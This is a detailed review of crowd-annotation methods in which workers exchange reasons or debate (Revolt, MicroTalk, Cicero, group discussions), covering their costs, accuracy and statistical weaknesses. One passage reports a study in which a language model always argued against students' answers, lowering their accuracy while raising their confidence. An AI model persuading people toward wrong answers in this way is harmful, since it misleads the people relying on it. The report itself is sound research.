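Asking for a reason on every item wastes effort where annotators agree. Revolt, a system by Chang and colleagues, collects labels first and asks for explanations only where they differ. It is meant for requesters without detailed guidelines, which are hard to write even for concepts that seem simple.

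Suppose a requester wants photographs of bicycles. Workers vote on each photo. They all accept the road bikes and reject the buses, so those photos are finished. The workers disagree about a toddler's balance bike and a bicycle symbol painted on a road. They explain their votes on these photos, perhaps writing "two wheels and handlebars, but no pedals". They then read each other's explanations and sort the disputed photos into categories such as "balance bikes" and "pictures of bicycles".

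Revolt's workers don't have to agree on whether a balance bike is a bicycle, because the requester decides that afterwards, once for the whole category. Chen and Zhang's discussion groups, by contrast, had to propose a rule. Revolt's requester can also change the definition later without collecting new labels, so a toy shop and a traffic survey could use the same labels even if only the toy shop counts balance bikes as bicycles.

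Chang and colleagues report that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines but cost more than conventional crowd labelling. A version in which workers did not collaborate was less accurate than Revolt and cost even more. Revolt's categories can justify the extra cost if they save the requester from having to relabel the data under a new definition. For a requester who already has a settled standard and will use the labels once, written guidelines are probably cheaper.

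Revolt, like sorting items by their ranges, misses errors that all the annotators share. If every worker accepts a moped as a bicycle, for example, the requester never sees a "mopeds" category. Workers vote independently, but they write their reasons knowing that someone disagrees, which may lead them to defend a vote they would otherwise have reconsidered.

### Reasons written by language models

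An annotator can now paste an item into a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and get a fluent reason for either label. This is especially a problem in deliberation because other annotators will read that reason and may change their labels. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that LLM-written arguments swayed how plausible people rated answers to commonsense questions. If several annotators use the same model, their reasons may also repeat its mistakes even though they look independent.

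It's uncertain how many crowd workers now use LLMs to write their reasons. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers relied on LLMs for tasks that involved producing text, but the rate for one-sentence reasons could be quite different. In the 2026 study, the researchers told participants not to use outside LLMs. Some participants pasted in text, and the researchers judged from its content and the completion times that LLMs had probably written it.

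A ban on LLM use is therefore weak on its own, and researchers usually add other safeguards. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, combined a ban with blocks on known browser agents (programs that can complete online tasks on their own). The interface also flagged participants who selected and copied an item's text. The researchers accept that no protocol can rule out LLM use. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected people's preferences, asked for written reasons on 28% of annotations after a training phase. Its researchers audited those reasons and removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted them in or appeared to have used AI.

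*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, an earlier experiment cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), found that asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to copy text reduced LLM use but did not end it.

These safeguards can conflict with the way a protocol collects reasons. McDonnell and colleagues' workers had to copy and paste their passages, so a system that flags copying would have flagged every honest worker. Letting annotators highlight the passage inside the interface avoids this. It also leaves them less writing to hand over to an LLM. They could still use an LLM to pick the passage, but other annotators can check it against the item.

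An annotator may copy a sentence to translate it or look up a word, so a flag doesn't prove that they skipped the work. To protect the discussion, the requester can withhold a flagged reason from the other annotators and ask for a new one, but still pay the annotator.

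## Showing each annotator one counterargument

In MicroTalk's delayed exchange, each annotator reads at most one stored counterargument per item, written by someone who gave the opposite answer. Drapeau and colleagues tested it on questions like the Lagos example, which ask whether a sentence implies that a person has lived in a place. Under the study's guidelines, visiting or working in a place isn't enough to count as having lived there, but annotators may assume that someone who has held national office or played for a national team has lived in that country. They have to judge by the sentence alone, even if they know more about the person.

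### Who gets which task

Workers read the guidelines, answered five practice questions with known answers and wrote a reason for each answer. Those who got at least three right moved on to the real sentences, where MicroTalk could give them three kinds of task. In an Assess task, they answered "true" or "false". In a Justify task, they explained their answer in a text box with no length limit. In a Reconsider task, they read an argument from someone who disagreed, then kept or changed their answer.

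MicroTalk stores at most one argument for each answer. When a new worker arrives, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The worker assesses the sentence.
2. If MicroTalk has no argument for the worker's answer, the worker writes one.
3. If it has an argument for the opposite answer, the worker reads it and reconsiders.
4. If a worker who has just written an argument then switches sides, MicroTalk deletes that argument.

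It brings in new workers until the budget for the sentence runs out, then combines everyone's latest answers by majority vote or expectation maximization.

The deletion rule removes arguments that didn't convince their own writers, but the algorithm doesn't otherwise check what people write. The first worker never sees a counterargument, because nobody has written one yet. Their argument is therefore never deleted or replaced, even if it's poor, and everyone who later gives the opposite answer reads it.

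### Asking for reasons early or late

A requester could save money by asking for reasons only after two workers disagree. Drapeau and colleagues compare this with asking from the start, using five workers who answer true, true, false, false, true. The table assumes that nobody switches after reading a counterargument.

| Worker | Answer | Reasons from the start | Reasons after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
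| 1 | True | Assess, Justify | Assess |
| 2 | True | Assess | Assess |
| 3 | False | Assess, Justify, Reconsider | Assess, Justify |
| 4 | False | Assess, Reconsider | Assess |
| 5 | True | Assess, Reconsider | Assess, Justify, Reconsider |
| Total at $0.05 a task | | 10 tasks, $0.50 | 8 tasks, $0.40 |

Waiting to collect reasons saves ten cents, but only one worker reconsiders instead of three. Worker 4 has nothing to read because workers 1 and 2 left without explaining why they answered "true". Each reconsideration costs about $0.17 when MicroTalk collects reasons from the start and $0.40 when it waits. To get three reconsiderations by waiting, the requester would have to hire two more workers, for a total of 12 tasks and $0.60.

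If all five workers agree, asking for a justification early wastes one Justify task and raises the item's cost from $0.25 to $0.30. That adds an extra $45 for every 900 unanimous items, so waiting makes sense when disputes are rare. MicroTalk collects justifications early because it was designed for hard questions.

These prices don't include bonuses. Workers could earn another $0.05 for a high-quality argument and $0.05 for being right after reconsidering, which would raise the cost of the ten tasks to as much as $0.75. The total cost also grows if workers change their minds. If worker 3 switches to "true", MicroTalk deletes their argument and worker 4 has to write a new one, which makes 11 tasks.

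### Effect on individual workers

Drapeau and colleagues first compared workers on ten sentences. The 51 workers who did only Assess tasks were right 59% of the time. Another 116 workers did all three tasks on every sentence, and their final answers were right 71% of the time. The researchers call this rise of 12 percentage points a 20% improvement, measured relative to the 59%.

Workers in the larger group were already right 66% of the time before they read a counterargument, so 7 of the 12 points came before any exchange of arguments. As in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment, having to write a reason may have made workers more careful or driven away careless ones. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but Drapeau and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a difference in who took part.

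Such a difference between the groups can't explain the other 5 points, because the same people gave both answers. But nobody was told about a disagreement without also seeing an argument, so some of the gain could come from taking a second look or from conformity. Workers also read better arguments than MicroTalk would normally give them. For each sentence, the researchers picked an argument from an earlier run, written by the worker who had been most accurate on the other sentences. A requester can't do this without reference answers.

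### A set of sentences with one right answer

The choice of sentences is a bigger problem, because the right answer was "true" for all of them. To find hard ones, the researchers ranked sentences by how far earlier workers' labels differed from the reference answers. In 20 of the 25 hardest, the person had lived in the place, and the experiments used only those 20.

The experiment can't distinguish better judgment from a greater willingness to answer "true". Suppose that writing and reading arguments makes people more likely to answer "true" whatever the sentence says, and that the share of "true" answers rises from 59% to 71%. Accuracy on the experiment's sentences would rise by the same amount, because the right answer to all of them is "true". On sentences where the right answer is "false", accuracy would fall from 41% to 29%, and on an even mix it would stay at 50%.

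A push towards "true" is plausible because "true" is easier to argue for. A worker arguing for it can point to a national office and the rule that covers it, whereas someone arguing for "false" can often say only that the sentence doesn't establish the claim. Workers who had to justify calling a web page "not relevant" faced a similar difficulty. A requester who wants to try MicroTalk should test it on both true and false items and report the accuracy for each separately.

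### When bad arguments persuade

In an early prototype, almost as many workers switched away from a right answer as switched to one. Drapeau and colleagues also tested whether better arguments would help. On five sentences, they showed each worker either an argument from another worker or one that the researchers had written together. Workers changed 20% of their answers after reading other workers' arguments and 46% after reading the researchers'. Their final accuracy was 71% with other workers' arguments and 80% with the researchers', but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

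The share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same in both groups, so the researchers' arguments led more people to switch both to the right answer and away from it. Drapeau and colleagues don't report how many switched each way, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If both groups started out equally accurate, the researchers' arguments caused 26 more changes per 100 answers and produced 9 more right answers. That implies about two changes to the right answer for every change away from it, and a starting accuracy of about 64%.

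For arguments written by workers, this means that roughly 37% of wrong answers were corrected and 10% of right answers lost. Whether such a trade raises accuracy depends on how many people start out right. If *p* is the share of right answers at the start, *s* the chance that someone with a wrong answer switches and *r* the chance that someone with a right answer does, then accuracy afterwards is

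$$p' = p(1-r) + (1-p)s$$

Accuracy rises only if *s*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With the estimates above, it rises as long as fewer than about 79% of workers start out right. If 90% do, accuracy falls to about 85%. Workers are probably harder to persuade on easy items, so the real loss may be smaller. Still, the calculation is a reason to reserve counterarguments for items that many workers get wrong.

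*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of having only one right answer. In its first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. On the last question, which about half of the students had answered correctly, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 82% of students when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy went from 51% to 47%, while the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

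A fluent model that answers objections is far more persuasive than a crowd worker's stored paragraph, and the students had been unsure about the last question. The results are therefore a warning about what can happen when people can't check an argument, but they don't show how well MicroTalk would perform. They are also a reason not to treat a rise in confidence after reconsideration as a sign that the new answer is right.

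### Filtering workers by reading grade

After seeing workers fall for bad arguments, Drapeau and colleagues looked for a way to identify those who were less easily misled, whom they call "discerning workers". Questions from a law school admission test gave inconsistent results. Selecting workers who wrote long reasons worked well, but the researchers doubted that it would carry over to other tasks. They settled on the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a formula that estimates the school grade needed to read a text:

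$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A worker passed the filter if their reasons scored above the median on at least four of the five practice questions. Workers who passed were right 63% of the time before reading a counterargument and 78% afterwards. For all workers, the figures were 66% and 71%. Those who passed were therefore no better at the task to begin with, but they seem to have gained more from the counterarguments.

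The formula measures only word and sentence length. One worker's whole argument that George W. Bush had lived in the United States was "He was president", which scores 5.2. "The guidelines exclude workplaces. She only works there." is a much better answer to the misreading in the Lagos example, but it scores 5.1. Joining its two sentences with "and" raises the score to 6.3 without improving the argument.

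Complex writing doesn't guarantee a right answer. Drapeau and colleagues print four arguments about Bush, two from accurate workers and two from inaccurate ones. Both inaccurate workers argue for the right answer. One accurate worker reasons carefully to the wrong answer, suggesting that Bush might have led another country involved in the negotiations that the sentence describes.

The 78% is also probably too optimistic. The researchers tried several ways of selecting workers and applied the filter after collecting the answers, and their significance test (p = 0.026) doesn't allow for those attempts. They attribute a rise from 58% to 78% to "presenting arguments from" discerning workers. This is misleading because the filter selected the people who read the arguments, most of which came from workers who hadn't passed it. The 58% also comes from different workers in another experiment. *Cicero*,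 a later paper by Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), reports that the filter had only a limited effect in pilots and that MicroTalk's method produced a gain of 6.8 points.

Language models make the filter even harder to trust. *A Penny for Your Prompts*, which used data from 2025, flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% of those on Prolific, another recruitment platform, as likely users of language models. On one open question, the flagged participants wrote a median of 31 words, against 12 for the others, and raters found their answers more polished. But only 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a reading comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. The paper did not calculate reading grades, but a requester who selects for complex writing today could well end up with people who paste in text and give the task less attention.

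### Comparison at equal cost

The money spent on arguments could instead buy more votes. To compare the two, Drapeau and colleagues collected answers to all 20 sentences from 68 workers who did only Assess tasks and 37 who went through MicroTalk. They ran 1,000 simulations of each method, hiring workers in random order and spending up to $1.20 per sentence. The best version of MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy. Assess tasks alone reached 64% when the answers were combined by expectation maximization and 58% by majority vote.

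Extra votes added little because workers made the same mistakes. If every worker had an independent 58% chance of getting each sentence right, a majority of eleven would be right 71% of the time. The majority vote stayed at 58%, which suggests that most workers were wrong on the same eight or so of the 20 sentences.

Much of MicroTalk's advantage seems to depend on the filter. At $0.30 per sentence, MicroTalk without the filter did only as well as Assess tasks alone. With the filter, it reached 77% at $0.40 per sentence, against 64% for Assess tasks with expectation maximization.

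The budgets also leave out the cost of training and filtering workers. At $0.05 a task, the five practice questions and their reasons cost $0.50 per worker. If a third of workers pass, the requester spends $1.50 for each worker kept. Spread over 20 sentences, that is 7.5 cents per sentence, which is more than the cost of an extra Assess task, but it would hardly matter over thousands of sentences.

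The comparison is also based on little data. The gap between 84% and 64% is only four sentences. The simulation stopped at $1.20 because it had used up every worker who passed the filter. That amount pays for only 24 tasks, so there may have been only about a dozen such workers. Reshuffling the same workers 1,000 times measures how much their order matters, but not how other workers would do on other sentences.

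Expectation maximization may also do worse on this set than on a mix of true and false sentences. It gives more weight to workers who agree with each other, even when most of them wrongly answer "false", and this set has no false sentences to correct its estimates.

### Why showing both sides first did not help

Drapeau and colleagues found in a pilot that workers were no more likely to answer correctly when they saw an argument for each answer before choosing. The researchers don't explain why, but others got the same result on a different task.

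In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers also saw selected passages from the story, and some saw the passages and an argument for each of two answers. The passages made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. The researchers suggested that the arguments might have failed because their writers had worked separately and didn't address each other's points.

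A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether rebuttals would help by adding one to each argument. When participants had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they answered 72.2% of questions correctly with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with neither. The difference was not significant, but the result doesn't support the idea that the arguments had failed to help because they lacked rebuttals.

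A more likely explanation is that two competent arguments largely cancel out for someone who has no view yet. In a Reconsider task, the worker has already read the sentence and reached an answer. A worker who has just inferred from a woman's job in Lagos that she lives there can recognise that step when they read a counterargument to it. If the same worker reads both arguments first, they may pick the one that sounds better without ever working through the sentence. The writers also had different motives. MicroTalk's workers argued for answers they believed, while Parrish and colleagues assigned each writer an answer and paid a bonus when it won, even if it was wrong.

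None of these explanations has been tested directly, but asking for an answer first also preserves the independent label.

### Items with many possible answers

On a true/false question, an argument for one answer is also an argument against the other, so two stored arguments are enough for everyone. With more options, an argument for one answer may not count against all the others. Suppose workers have to choose a dog's breed from a list of ten. "It has a curly coat, so it's a poodle" might correct someone who chose Labrador, but it won't help someone who chose Irish water spaniel, which also has a curly coat.

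Chen, Bragg and colleagues point out that with ten options, a prepared argument would have to refute the nine others, which makes it too long to be practical. The requester could instead store a separate argument for each pair of chosen and rival answers, but ten options would need 90 arguments. Three options would need six, which is manageable.

A counterargument can also move someone from one wrong answer to another. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), language models read each other's reasoning. Of the 487 changes of answer that the study attributes to a peer's reasoning, 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong and 36% from one wrong answer to another. The models aren't crowd workers, but a requester whose task has many answer options should count the same three kinds of change. If the options can be reduced to a few yes/no questions, such as "Does this dog have webbed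 feet?", MicroTalk's two stored arguments are again enough.

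## Running live debates between two annotators

In Cicero, the system that Chen and colleagues built as the successor to MicroTalk, two workers with different answers argue in a live chat. Each can ask what the other meant or point out a mistake, which MicroTalk workers can't do with a stored argument. Live chat also makes debate practical on questions with ten options, because a worker only has to argue against the one their partner chose.

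### How Cicero pairs workers

Workers first pass a training stage and then answer questions alone. In the experiments, they answered every question before their first chat, so debate could not influence their independent labels. An automatic assigner then pairs two workers to chat about a question if their current answers differ and they have not discussed it with each other before. With five workers, a question can lead to at most ten chats, one per pair. The requester can also stop earlier, such as when a set share of workers agree.

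For the "lived in" sentences, the chat opens with the reasons both workers wrote earlier. Either worker can end it by reporting that they agree or that they can't reach agreement. Chen and colleagues also tried layouts based on social media replies and on lists of pros and cons, but these were cumbersome in pilots.

A worker may debate the same question with several partners in turn, which lets a minority answer spread. Suppose five workers read the sentence about the woman who works in Lagos. Worker A correctly answers "false" because the guidelines exclude workplaces, and the other four answer "true".

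| Chat | Pair | Result | Answering "false" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B switches | A, B |
| 2 | B and C | C switches | A, B, C |
| 3 | A and D | Neither switches | A, B, C |
| 4 | C and D | D switches | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A and E | E switches | Everyone |

B and C agree at the start, so they have nothing to debate until A persuades B. A fails to convince D and can't try again, but C can make the same point in different words.

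A wrong minority could win in the same way. Suppose the other four start with "false" and A insists that nobody could hold a job in Lagos without living there. If B finds this convincing and repeats it to C, the same five chats can leave everyone with the wrong answer.

The more likely outcome depends on how often right and wrong arguments persuade people. In *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, Tullis and Goldstone (2020) studied 208 students who answered questions in class, discussed them with a neighbour and answered again. When partners disagreed, students with a wrong answer switched to the right one 42% of the time, and students with the right answer switched to a wrong one 21% of the time.

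Call these two rates *s* and *r*, as before. Suppose that at most one worker switches in each chat and that chats continue until all *n* workers agree. If *i* of them start out right, the probability that everyone ends up right is

$$P = \frac{1-(r/s)^i}{1-(r/s)^n}$$

With the students' rates, a lone worker with the right answer in a group of five would win over the whole group 52% of the time, and a lone worker with the wrong answer would do so 3% of the time. If the wrong argument were more persuasive and the two rates were swapped, the lone wrong worker would win 52% of the time. These figures assume that the same two workers can debate more than once. Cicero doesn't allow this, so some real groups would run out of new pairs before they agreed.

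Pairing has another advantage over stored counterarguments. When 90% of workers start out right, MicroTalk can show a wrong argument to nine people for every one who reads a right argument, which can lower accuracy. On a true/false question, a Cicero chat always pairs one right worker with one wrong worker, so the average gain is *s* − *r* right answers per chat, however many workers started out right. At the students' rates, that is 0.21.

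Confidence only partly explained the students' final answers. When partners disagreed, the final answer matched the more confident partner's only 58% of the time. At equal levels of confidence, the odds of keeping an answer were about 4.5 times as high if it was right. But these questions called for reasoning about course material. Tullis and Goldstone warn that discussion may strengthen the wrong answer on simple factual or perceptual questions that most people get wrong.

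Their results also support pairing people who disagree, since students whose partner agreed with them changed their answer less than 3% of the time. *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* reports that students who started out right benefited more from a partner who was wrong than from one who was right. But Cicero, like Revolt, misses errors that everyone shares.

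### Teaching workers to argue

In early pilots, many debates made no progress because one or both workers didn't understand the instructions. Workers who cited the guidelines were better at convincing their partners, but each referred to the guidelines differently, which caused confusion. Chen and colleagues rewrote the "lived in" guidelines as five short rules with names that workers could type in a chat. One worker argued that the rule "NonCountry" applied because Louisiana isn't a country. The guidelines' assumption about national officials doesn't extend to city officials, who may live outside the city.

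An interactive tutorial introduces the rules one by one, with a question and immediate feedback on each. Workers then take a six-question quiz, which they may retry once. In the "lived in" experiment, they also had to correctly annotate three simple sentences with known answers. Sixty-four percent of the workers recruited for debates passed.

The training also covers how to argue. After answering a practice question, workers pick the best reason from a list and learn what is wrong with the others. A bad reason might cite no rule, misapply one or read too much into the sentence, as in "She works in Lagos, so she must rent a flat there."

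In Chen and colleagues' pilots, the reading-grade filter used by Drapeau and colleagues didn't raise quality and left far fewer workers. Once the training and quiz were in place, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between reading grade and initial accuracy. Selecting workers by their accuracy on questions with known answers didn't work either, because it didn't teach them the rules.

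The evidence for the training comes from these pilots. No experiment compared trained and untrained workers, so it isn't clear how much the rule names, the quiz or the practice with reasons contributed to Cicero's success.

### Debates compared with single counterarguments

In the main experiment, workers answered and debated 23 difficult "lived in" sentences, split into three batches with 9, 16 and 13 workers. Another 12 workers went through all the sentences in a version of MicroTalk. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points with debates and by 6.8 with MicroTalk's single counterarguments (p = 0.0143). The debates took workers far more time.

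Part of the debate group's larger gain may come from hearing more opposing arguments per sentence. Its workers averaged 7.7 chats over seven or eight sentences, or about one per sentence, while the others saw 16.8 counterarguments over 23 sentences, or about 0.7. The experiment compares two whole protocols, so it can't isolate the effect of being able to reply.

The significance test also overstates the evidence. It treats each worker's improvement as independent, but workers in the same batch debated one another, so one person who understood the rules and explained them well could have corrected many partners. The 38 workers in the debate group therefore provide less evidence than 38 people who never met, and possibly not much more than three groups would.

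Cicero's test has the same flaw as MicroTalk's. Twenty of the 23 sentences come from the earlier set, in which the right answer is always "true", so anything that made annotators more likely to answer "true" would look like better judgment. Both groups worked on the same sentences, so this can explain the difference between them only if live partners sway annotators towards "true" more than stored arguments do. That is possible, since a live partner can keep pressing the point.

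Cicero's advantage over MicroTalk is smaller once the requester combines everyone's answers. Chen and colleagues report that when answers were combined using expectation maximization, Cicero's accuracy was 5 percentage points higher, or about one sentence out of 23. This was true even when a simulation gave MicroTalk a larger budget for more workers.

### A task with many options

The second experiment used a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Workers had to find the one word that fits a positive clue without fitting any negative clue. In a training example, the options are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". The answer is "card", because cards come in suits. The negative clues rule out the other two options, since a business is too close to a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. The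 real questions had seven to ten options.

Twelve workers each answered seven of these questions, and their average accuracy rose from 66.7% (56 of 84 answers) before the debates to 98.8% (83 of 84) afterwards.

The study had no comparison group, so the rise also includes whatever workers would have gained from a second look alone. They had a reason to take one because they earned a bonus for holding the right answer at the end of a debate. The questions also suited debate unusually well. Chen and colleagues wrote them to have one best answer and checked with expert testers that the arguments against the other options were convincing, so every debate had a winning argument to find.

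A requester who needs only one final answer per question might have done as well with a vote. If the initial errors were spread evenly across the seven questions, eight of the 12 workers chose the right word on each one, so the most popular answer was always right. Errors are rarely spread so evenly, but wrong votes can also split between several words, which helps the right answer win. The 98.8% shows that individual workers ended up with the right answer, but it doesn't show that the combined label improved.

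### What workers wrote to each other

Chen and colleagues classified the arguments in 147 chats about "lived in" sentences and 38 about word puzzles. These are the shares of chats containing each kind, among those that ended on the right answer:

| Pattern | What the worker does | "Lived in" | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refute | Says why the partner's answer is wrong | 42% | 59% |
| Query | Asks the partner to explain | 25% | 35% |
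| Counter | Responds to the partner's explanation | 34% | 14% |
| Previous | Reuses something from an earlier chat | 16% | 10% |

A stored argument can't provide queries or counters. Workers had more to ask about in the word puzzle, where the chat didn't begin with written reasons. The last row is evidence that workers carry arguments from one pair to the next. One worker told a partner, "I had window at first too, but someone else had bridge," then repeated that person's reasoning.

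The table doesn't show which kinds of argument work, because it gives no figures for chats that ended on a wrong answer or without agreement. For example, annotators named a rule in 75% of successful chats, but also in 70% of all chats, and Chen and colleagues found no significant link between naming a rule and convergence.

The median debate had seven messages in the word puzzle and five on the "lived in" sentences. Longer debates were more likely to converge on the right answer in the word puzzle (p < 0.05), but the number of messages made no significant difference on the "lived in" sentences. A minimum number of messages would therefore be hard to justify on a task with written rules. Even in the word puzzle, the correlation doesn't show that making people talk for longer would help.

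The researchers also classified why workers changed their answers. On the "lived in" sentences, they attributed 79% of changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement on what something in the question meant. Agreement on meaning accounted for 28% of changes in the word puzzle, which makes sense in a game about word meanings. None of the three categories covers conformity. Someone who types "OK, you're right" may only want to finish the chat, and this isn't always clear from the transcript.

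### Evidence from larger samples

Cicero's samples are small, but *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) tested a simpler kind of live discussion in three larger experiments. In these, 388 workers distinguished Siberian huskies from malamutes in photos, 382 transcribed licence plates and 250 transcribed short audio clips. On paired tasks, two workers answered separately, saw each other's answers, chatted for two minutes and could then revise. The system paired workers as they arrived, whether or not they disagreed.

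The researchers had every worker do both paired and solo tasks and randomized which came first, so workers could not choose the kind they preferred. On all three tasks, answers given after discussion had significantly fewer errors than solo answers. In the photo task, the majority vote was wrong on about 20% of images when people worked alone and about 10% when they discussed them.

A push towards one answer can't explain the results for transcription, which has no "true" or "false" side. The prospect of meeting a partner doesn't explain much either. It made people spend longer on the photos, but it significantly improved their first answers only on the audio clips. Most of the gain came after they saw their partner's answer and started to chat. The experiments don't separate those two steps, and in transcription, seeing a second person's answer may help even without discussion.

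Discussion didn't make people better at working alone afterwards. Ho and Yin found no significant improvement on later solo tasks. In a follow-up on nutrition, people improved only when the later tasks used related concepts and an expert had given feedback, and the feedback was probably responsible. After Cicero's debates, workers got 73.9% of four new "lived in" sentences right, against 66.7% for workers who hadn't debated, but this difference wasn't significant either. So a requester shouldn't count on a few debates to train people for the rest of a job.

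*Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing* (Tang, Ho and Yin, 2019) addresses a side effect of pairing, which is that partners' answers become more alike. Its method determines during the job whether another discussion is worth paying for.

### Labels without one best answer

None of these experiments tested live debates between two people on contested labels. Cicero's quiz also screens out some disagreements. If condescension counts as toxic under the rules, an annotator who keeps rejecting that rule will fail the quiz and never reach a debate. That is fine for prescriptive labelling but defeats the purpose of descriptive labelling.

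*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) included a contested task but replaced the human partner with a language model. The model, instructed to stay impartial and use no outside knowledge, asked workers to explain and defend their labels. Each of 133 workers discussed one product review that might be sarcastic and one sentence about where someone had lived or died. They changed 24% of their labels on the sentences and 6% on the reviews. In Schaekermann and colleagues' live group discussions of the same items, workers changed 8% on the sentences and 11% on the reviews. Neither study alone shows that people always hold on more firmly to contested labels.

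On the 21 sentences with reference answers, final accuracy was 65% with the model and 49% in the earlier groups. But about three quarters of the changes on sentences went from "expressed" to "not expressed". A partner that keeps asking for evidence could easily cause such a shift, which raises accuracy only if enough sentences don't express the relation. The two accuracy figures also come from separate experiments, published seven years apart. And because the model doesn't pass on other annotators' reasons, workers can't learn from each other's good arguments.

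Cicero's repeated pairing becomes a problem when annotators disagree about values. Two annotators who disagree about whether something is condescending can report that they cannot agree, but this only ends their chat. The assigner can then pair each of them with someone else who disagrees. An annotator who holds out may have to defend the same opinion against one worker after another until they give in, leave or run out of partners.

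## Running group discussions that may end unresolved

Schaekermann and colleagues designed their 2018 workflow on the assumption that some disagreements should remain unresolved. Small groups of crowd workers discuss a disputed item in two rounds and don't have to agree. Cicero, by contrast, keeps pairing annotators who disagree.

### The four stages

The stages started an hour apart, and each took workers about 15 minutes.

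1. **Label alone.** Workers label ten items, rate their confidence and highlight their evidence. They also predict whether most people, about half or only a few will agree with them. Anyone who expects disagreement picks the likely reasons from a list.
2. **Discuss.** The system puts workers into groups of three that disagree about an item. Everyone has to explain their label in at least one chat message.
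3. **Discuss again and revise.** Everyone posts at least one more message, then privately chooses one of the two labels or "irresolvable" and rates their confidence again. They also say why they now think the group disagreed.
4. **See the outcome.** Members see each other's final labels and explain why they kept or changed their own.

With only two labels, three people who disagree always split two to one, so each group starts with one dissenter. The list of reasons has six options: a fuzzy definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, and a case that depends on personal taste.

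Most of the rules guard against a particular problem:

| Rule | Problem it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Text chat under pseudonyms | Members defer to a confident voice or a known person |
| Random groups | The same mix of views meets every time |
| A message from everyone in each round | Someone votes without giving a reason |
| Final labels hidden until the last stage | Members adjust their vote to match the others |
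| "Irresolvable" as a final answer | Members agree only because they have to pick a label |
| Filler items | Workers avoid disagreement to save themselves work |

To protect the independent labels, the workflow fills each worker's list up to ten with extra items to label alone. Without this filler, someone who disagreed with others on nine items would have to attend nine discussions, while someone who disagreed on none would get the same pay for doing nothing. Workers would soon learn to give whatever label they expected others to give.

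Workers can choose "irresolvable" only after the discussion. Khadar and colleagues likewise offered "Not Sure" only at the end, so that people had to commit to a view first. Workers chose "irresolvable" for only about 3% of the labels in the 2018 data, and Khadar and colleagues' participants chose "Not Sure" for only 2%. Most unresolved items are therefore probably ones on which people kept different labels, and a requester who counts only "irresolvable" answers will miss them.

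### Disagreement about sarcasm and about facts

Schaekermann and colleagues tested the workflow on 40 Amazon reviews, which workers labelled as sarcastic or not, and 40 sentences that might state where someone had lived or died. Workers disagreed more about the reviews, with a mean label entropy of 0.85 bits (equivalent to a split of roughly 72 to 28), than about the sentences, with 0.61 bits (roughly 85 to 15).

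The researchers take this as confirmation that sarcasm is the more subjective task. However, they had picked reviews on which five earlier annotators split three to two, the closest split possible, and they did not select the sentences that way. The entropy figures describe these two sets of items, but they don't show how much people disagree about sarcasm in general.

Workers gave different reasons for disagreement about the sentences and the reviews. Before the discussion, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement about the sentences, compared with 4% for the reviews. Contradictory evidence was expected to cause disagreement by 18% for the sentences and 43% for the reviews. After the discussion, 43% blamed a fuzzy definition for disagreement about the reviews, compared with 28% for the sentences. A reviewer who praises a product's "elegant" box and then describes throwing the product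 away gives readers evidence both for and against sarcasm, and the task had no definition of sarcasm to settle the question.

Missing context meant something different in the sentence task, because its guidelines told workers not to guess at missing information. If a sentence says only that a woman works in Lagos, a worker who objects that it doesn't say where she lives has given the reason to answer "not expressed". Schaekermann and colleagues suggest reminding anyone who selects "missing context" of the rule against guessing. Finding more context would be the wrong response here, although Chen and Zhang recommend it for ambiguous items in general.

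Workers were poor at predicting disagreement. Their balanced accuracy was 61% on the sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and no better than chance on the reviews. Fewer than 1% of their predictions were that most people would disagree with them. They were right more often when they predicted disagreement than agreement, but they missed many disputed items. A prediction of disagreement is therefore a reason to look at an item, but the lack of one is no reason to skip it. The researchers scored these predictions on only ten items per task, so the figures could easily change with other items.

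### Which groups reached agreement

Schaekermann and colleagues counted an item as resolved if all remaining group members agreed on one of the two original labels. They then used logistic regression to estimate how features of a group changed its odds of resolving an item, meaning the probability that it resolves the item divided by the probability that it doesn't.

The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. For example, a ratio of 0.5 means that a feature halves the odds of agreement.

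| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every member calls the item subjective, against none | 0.12 | 0.02–0.59 |
| Every member blames a fuzzy definition, against none | 0.23 | 0.08–0.66 |
| Every member cites contradictory evidence, against none | 0.23 | 0.06–0.81 |
| Least and most active members write equally much, against one writing almost everything | 0.23 | 0.06–0.84 |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | 0.51 | 0.27–0.98 |
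| Sarcasm task, compared with sentences | 1.84 | 0.91–3.73 |

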